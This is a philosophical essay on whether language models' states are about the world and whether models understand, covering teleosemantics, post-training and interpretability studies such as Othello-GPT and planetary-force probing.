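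How children learn names gives another reason to doubt the objection. A child who has never left Canada learns what "Paris" refers to from adults who correct her according to their own beliefs. If such correction made a state about the adults' beliefs, her thoughts would be about what adults believe about Paris rather than about the city, and hardly anyone accepts that conclusion.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023; published in 2026 in a delayed issue) argues that children and frogs have their own connection to the world, while models only borrow one from the people who judge their texts. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the animal whose states track flies is also the one that benefits from catching them. In preference training, the judge is in contact with the world and the model receives only her verdict on a text.

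This argument combines two objections, that the model's standard of success comes from others and that the model has no contact with Paris. These should be considered separately. A dog trained to find explosives has no use for them, and it gets a biscuit when its handler believes it has found some. The standard is entirely the handler's, but the dog's state still seems to be about explosives, because the dog can smell them. The source of the standard is therefore not an obstacle by itself, and the argument depends on the model's lack of contact with Paris.

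Cojocariu argues that a frog's state depends on present contact with the fly and stops if the fly goes away, whereas a model's states depend only on old text. If settlers took a model to Mars, it might go on recommending a walk outside for fresh air until someone trained it on text from Mars. If France moved its capital to Lyon tomorrow, a model with fixed weights and no access to news would still answer "Paris". But a sailor alone at sea would give the same answer, and we would say that her belief had become false, which could happen only if it was about France all along. So the model's being out of date does not show that its state is about nothing.

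Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, raises a different doubt about post-training. Post-training is a relatively minor adjustment to a model that can already write impressively, so it would be odd if it made the difference between states that are about the world and states that are not. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's states can be about something whether or not the system is impressive. For example, a frog's states can be about flies even though a frog can't write.

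Post-training could give a new function to a state that pretraining produced, much as natural selection did with penguins' wings. Their ancestors' wings were for flying, but penguins' flippers are now for swimming, because recent selection has kept them for that. Post-training would have this effect only if it would have changed the state had the model's answers been false. That may hold for answers about the capital of France, which judges are likely to check. If no judge ever asked about a particular village, the state behind the model's answers about it would have only the function it got from pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a limit of this kind, since they claim content only for areas where preference training has emphasised accuracy. On their theory, a model's states may therefore be about the world for some subjects and not for others, even if its answers are equally good.

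### Why cameras and robot bodies are not enough

If a text-only model can have states about Paris after post-training, then images and bodies aren't necessary for having such states. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they aren't sufficient either. Their example for images is CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from the web. CLIP would match a photograph of the Eiffel Tower with the words "Eiffel Tower", but training rewarded it only for pairing the right files. They doubt that this training gives CLIP's states the function of tracking anything beyond the files.

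This is hard to reconcile with their argument that pretraining on text prediction can favour states that track the facts behind the text. The tower causes both the photograph and its caption, so training CLIP to match the two should, for the same reason, favour states that track the tower. Either CLIP is a better candidate than they allow, or the argument from pretraining is weaker than they suggest.

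Their example of a language model with a body is SayCan, a robot that uses the model to break an instruction into simple steps, which other software carries out. Nobody retrained the model based on whether the robot succeeded, so moving the robot around Paris would add nothing to what the model's Paris state is about, even if the robot's camera were pointing at Notre-Dame.

A body can help fix what a system's states are about when training depends on what the body does. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from a combination of images, language and records of a robot's movements. They argue that training keeps some of these systems' states because those states help choose successful actions. However, many robot models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Their training rewards matching the demonstrator's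 movements, and success matters only because people chose to record successful attempts. The same problem arises in pretraining on text, which rewards matching words instead of movements.

A model rewarded for results would have a history more like the frog's. Suppose a model learned to plan train journeys and received a reward only when a passenger's ticket was scanned at a station in Paris. The reward would depend on arrivals in Paris rather than on a judge's opinion about the city, even though the model would have no camera or body and would receive only text. Its states might not correspond to any human concept, a possibility that Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously for models in general. For example, the state that led to successful journeys might track places that passengers can reach by rail before midnight, and the model might then classify Paris differently during a rail strike.

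## What this means for saying that a language model understands

Someone who relied on a journey planner like this might say that it understands the French railways. Whether they would be right depends on what "understand" means as well as on how the planner works. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% of whom thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "understand" for several different abilities.

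### Sentences, reasons and subjects

Understanding a sentence means knowing what it says, and often what the speaker is implying. If a manager's reference for a former employee mentions only that she was always on time, a reader who understands it will suspect that there was little else to praise. Language models can draw many conclusions of this kind, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. We normally judge such understanding by what someone can do now, so we can agree that a Dutch colleague understands English without knowing how she learned it.

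History can still help settle what a sentence means, since "water" refers to one liquid on Earth and another on Putnam's Twin Earth. But a person on Earth and her double understand the word equally well. Meaningful output isn't enough to show understanding, because a sentence can have a meaning that its producer doesn't understand. Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a model's words can get their meaning from the existing public language, even if the model has no thoughts.

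*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher James Woodward's view that understanding why something happens means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who has memorised the sentence "salt melts ice because it lowers the freezing point of water" doesn't understand why salt works if they can't say whether sugar would help (it would, though less) or whether salt would work at −30°C (it wouldn't). This kind of understanding also depends on what a person can do now, so a driver who read about salt and a chemist who tested it both understand why it works if they can both answer such questions.

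Understanding a subject, such as chemistry or the French railways, means grasping how its parts fit together, and it comes in degrees. Someone who knows Newton's laws understands the planets more deeply than someone who knows only that their orbits are ellipses, because the ellipses follow from the laws. For most subjects, it doesn't matter how a person came to understand them, but love may be an exception. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, meaning that the daughter hasn't experienced it.

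### Recent definitions of machine understanding

Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for a list of times. EQUATION calculates

distance in metres = ½ × 9.8 × (time in seconds)²

which gives 19.6 metres for two seconds. On a test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because EQUATION ignores air resistance. If understanding consists of doing well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling better. If it consists of having the right internal model, EQUATION does, since it represents how distance depends on time. Someone who defines understanding by abilities can also prefer EQUATION, as long as the abilities include dealing with new cases. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer unless that time is in its table.

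Chen and colleagues don't choose between these definitions. They treat the right history and felt experience as requirements that a theorist can add to either. Without these requirements, learning from data instead of experience matters to understanding only if it leaves the learner with a worse internal model or fewer abilities.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) hold in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a model understands what it is doing if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal states and connections that match the features of the subject that matter for the task. The circuitry must be active, correctly applied and in control of the answer. In one of their examples, researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and had it suggest another symptom to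 ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated an internal state for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that state had activated the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed the state, the model suggested decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a bile duct or gallbladder disorder. So the model had reached its answer through the diagnosis, not just by associating the words in the question with the words in the answer.

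This definition doesn't restrict how a model acquires its circuitry, except that the match with the subject must not be accidental. That might exclude a network whose weights arose by chance, but not one that learned from records. The definition may seem too permissive, because a pocket calculator has sound circuitry for addition and few people would say it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply with a distinction from their earlier work. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats mastery of a general principle as the highest of three levels, above knowing facts about the world and having concepts, which connect different appearances of the same thing. A calculator has a procedure for adding, but nothing in it connects the numeral 7 with seven apples.

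*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that networks can have real understanding but describes it as fragmented, because the networks often lack the small set of reusable principles that science aims for.

### What words could mean to a model

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts opinions about models' grasp of language by two questions: whether models know how words are related (for instance, that every car is a vehicle), and whether their words refer to things.

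| View | Does the model grasp relations between words? | Do its words refer to things? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Relations only | Yes | No |
| Internal map | Yes | Yes, because its internal structure matches the world's |
| Borrowed reference | Yes | Yes, through chains of earlier speakers |
| Feedback | Yes | Only after training on people's responses |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through internal structure and outside connections |

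Bender and Koller's octopus argument supports the "syntax only" view. Søgaard rejects it because models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to guess missing words, and good guesses depend on knowing how words are related. As evidence for the internal map, Søgaard cites researchers who lined up the word representations of two languages by their shape alone, without a dictionary, and extracted translations. This shows that the two languages' texts share a structure, but it is weaker evidence that either set of representations is about dogs or cars. Søgaard partly allows for this by calling the result "weak" reference, which connects words with another representation of the world rather than with the world itself.

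The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill defended the "relations only" view in 2022, arguing that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, an idea known as conceptual role semantics. Part of the meaning of "aunt", for example, is that an aunt is a parent's sister and that anyone who has an aunt is a niece or nephew. Text is full of evidence about such relations because people rely on them when they write. Millière and Buckner report that Piantadosi and Hill also consider "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" meaningful, although neither has a clear object in the world to refer to.

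Millière and Buckner list several objections. If a concept's meaning depends on all its relations, changing one belief may change the meaning of every word, and a model's words would get new meanings at every step of training. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that meanings can be similar without being identical, as they would also have to say about two people who disagree about whales. A harder question is whether statistical patterns amount to inferences. After "Ann is Tom's aunt, so Tom is Ann's", a model gives "nephew" a high probability, but this could reflect either a grasp of what follows or just common patterns in text. Looking inside the model might settle which. The philosopher Ned Block, an early defender of conceptual role semantics, also required concepts to connect perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in the ordinary sense.

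These objections are stronger for some words than for others. Mitchell and Krakauer report the view that understanding "tickle" requires connecting the word with a sensation, not with another word. A model can still learn from relations between words that tickling makes children laugh and that people can't easily tickle themselves. Such relations probably supply most of what someone needs to understand a law about inheritance. If models can also borrow reference from human speakers, even the meaning of "Paris" doesn't have to come from relations alone.

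### Two robots in a greenhouse

Suppose a robot tends tomatoes in a greenhouse for ten years and learns from what happens to them. Engineers train a second robot entirely on the first robot's records, and by coincidence it ends up with the same weights, in an identical body. Both can explain that the black patches on the bottom of the fruit come from a shortage of calcium, and that irregular watering makes this worse. Both can work out what would happen if someone changed the watering. They will always respond in the same way in the same circumstances.

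The robots therefore understand equally well why the tomatoes rot. They also seem to understand the sentence "tomatoes need calcium" equally well, since the records came from real tomatoes. But their pasts differ, so if each reports that it once killed the plant by the door, only the robot that was there is right. The other is mistaken about its own history. Finding out how engineers had trained it could correct that mistake, but wouldn't help it understand tomatoes any better.

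History seems to matter more for understanding an individual. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. It has never met Alex B, who is similar in every relevant way, but it would have ended up in exactly the same state if it had treated her instead. We may want to say that it understands Alex and not Alex B. This is probably because its states are about Alex, since it could help Alex B just as well once it was introduced to her.

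Søgaard criticises the "feedback" view by imagining a pretrained model already so good at conversation that post-training changes none of its weights. On the feedback view, the resulting chatbot's words refer to things but the pretrained model's don't, although the two models are identical. If people then share copies of both online, only the copies descended from the chatbot will have words that refer. Søgaard finds this absurd. A defender could accept this result and compare the copies to identical people on Earth and Twin Earth, whose words refer to different things. But the comparison is imperfect, because both people's words refer to something, while the pretrained model's supposedly refer to nothing.

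The robot that learned from records still has a history that connects it with tomatoes. Swampman has no such history, and if teleosemantics is right, he understands no sentences. So understanding a sentence may require some connection with the world, but that connection needn't come from living through the events.

How a system learned is also evidence of what it can do. A law student's high exam score suggests that she can handle cases unlike those in the exam, because people who study law usually learn to do both. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that its score may not show the same ability to generalise. In practice, systems that learn in different ways rarely end up with the same abilities. Learners trained on another player's Atari games usually played worse than that player. We therefore have good reason to ask how a system learned if we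 can't test it thoroughly or look inside it.

### The machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges for a sensible reply. It could pass any test of conversation, but it would only be finding matches, and the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who wrote them. If the machine doesn't understand what it says, two systems can give the same answers but differ in understanding because they work differently. This is consistent with the greenhouse example, in which the robots also worked in the same way as each other.

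Experience doesn't make up for poor internal workings, so the real problem with LOOK-UP isn't that its replies came from programmers. Suppose that its table contained only distances it had measured itself by dropping objects. It would then have direct experience of falling objects, but it would still have nothing except a list. Chen and colleagues think it would be too generous to say that such a program understands gravity.

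A defender of ability-based definitions can reply that a finite table must eventually fail, as LOOK-UP does at 2.5 seconds. But Block can make the database large enough for any conversation a person could have in a lifetime. It would then fail only in conversations nobody could have, and it seems odd for understanding to depend on those conversations when we can look at how the machine works.

No real model could work entirely this way. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even the training text is too large to store in a model's weights. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, but its weights take up only 1.12 trillion bits, less than a tenth of a bit per token. Millière and Buckner note that models do memorise some passages word for word but also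 write text that isn't in their training data.

However, many networks have relied on shortcuts, which are more flexible than a table but still fall short of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. But words such as "not" in the possible answers helped to predict which was correct. When researchers removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

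### What researchers have found inside networks

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a network relies on shortcuts or an internal model by reading and changing its internal states. The classic example is Othello-GPT, which developed an internal record of the board from lists of moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that changing this record at several layers works better than changing it at one, because the network builds and uses the record gradually. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models and found that all of them developed a representation of the board's layout. But Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that Othello-GPT tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules.

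Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network draws on an underlying model when it has to learn something new. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means that predictions match exactly). They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

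force = G × (mass of the planet) × (mass of the sun) / distance²

where G is a constant, so a planet twice as far away feels a quarter of the force. A network that had already worked out the law should have learned this task easily. Instead its answers were poor, and a program that searched for the formula behind them found a different one for each sample of solar systems. According to one of these formulas, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance at all. When the researchers gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

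Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa's team had presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that it would learn to correct small errors, and let it see only the last two positions. For short time steps,

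next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions supply everything on the right except the acceleration, which depends on the force. Liu and colleagues could read the force from this network with an R² of about 0.999. When the network was given 100 positions, that figure fell to about 0.9, but they could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. Its method was now closer to Kepler's, which described the ellipses, than to Newton's, which explained them. It also made more accurate predictions than it had with two positions, just as LOOK-UP did better than EQUATION on the test.

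Reading the force from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, and the researchers had to know Newton's law to look for it. But both teams' networks learned from simulated records and had no contact with planets, so learning from records can't explain why one network represented forces so much better than another.

A 2026 study of another network also overturned an earlier negative result. In 2024 Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always suggested legal turns, but some of its routes implied impossible streets, and it did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time. The researchers concluded that it was far from having learned the street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague recovered an accurate map from inside the same network. The network made mistakes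 in using this map because it marked the taxi's position too weakly on unfamiliar journeys, so noise could make it act as if the taxi were at another junction.

Language models can have general procedures too. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and converts that to February. But the procedure didn't make the model reliable. With the standard wording, it correctly answered 92% of questions about weekdays and 81% of those about months, but with one other wording it correctly answered only 39% of questions about flight times.

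Some evidence gives reason to doubt that language models understand. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply the concepts they had defined. For example, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that these words don't rhyme. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that on a test called ENACT, leading models were close to chance at working out the results of several physical actions in a row, while people were highly accurate.

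Queloz and Beckmann think such failures can have several causes. A model may contain a sound procedure that other parts of the network override. Some models have circuitry that correctly distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones, but they are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as that all apples are vegetations. In people, explaining a rule and following it usually go together, so a failure at one casts doubt on the other, but in models the two abilities may depend on separate circuitry. A model can therefore fail despite having the relevant knowledge. The failure still matters, because people who rely on the model need the sound circuitry to determine its output. Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

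### Arguments from missing experience

Many arguments against machine understanding depend on the premise that understanding requires some kind of experience that models lack. Sometimes experience is required only by definition. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from "human-like, embodied, experiential understanding", and denies that models have the human kind. If human-like understanding includes experience by definition, a system without experience can't have it, but we can't infer from this what the system can explain or predict.

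Felt experience is most plausibly necessary for fully understanding sentences about feelings, or what a friend's grief is like. It isn't needed to understand why aspirin relieves pain, which a chemist who had never felt pain could work out. Some philosophers think it can deepen the understanding of other subjects. Someone who knows that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's may grasp this better by picturing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. Chen and colleagues suggest, however, that experience may help to produce understanding without being part of it. Perhaps people can form a good internal model of love only by loving someone, but their understanding would then lie in that internal model, which another system might acquire differently. An argument from felt experience would apply equally to text-only models and those trained by interaction, because training on pictures or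 rewards doesn't establish that a model feels anything, though nobody has shown that these models feel nothing.

If text-only models lack sensory contact that understanding requires, the argument could show that they don't fully understand sentences about colours or tastes. It could count against their understanding sentences about Paris only if they can't borrow reference from human speakers, and it is weak for sentences about numbers. It is also weak for understanding why salt melts ice, since chemists have written down what they observed. For whole subjects, sensory contact may affect how deeply a model understands rather than whether it understands at all. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that a system with pictures and descriptions of strawberries understands strawberries more deeply than one with descriptions alone. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra, which isn't a text-only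 model because its training included images and sound.

The case for interaction is strongest when understanding why something happens depends on an experiment that nobody has recorded, as with the drug whose records omitted how ill the patients were. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models struggle to work out what would happen if one thing changed, and recommends systems that treat their own actions as causes. It adds that even these systems can learn false causes if they train only on passive observations. Once someone has published the experiment, a reader can understand the result without repeating it. Practical skills are different, because a learner usually has to discover how its own body responds. The case for interaction applies most clearly to models that have only been pretrained. A model rewarded for writing programs that work has interacted with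 computers, so the argument doesn't show that it fails to understand code, though it might show that it doesn't know how to ride a bicycle.
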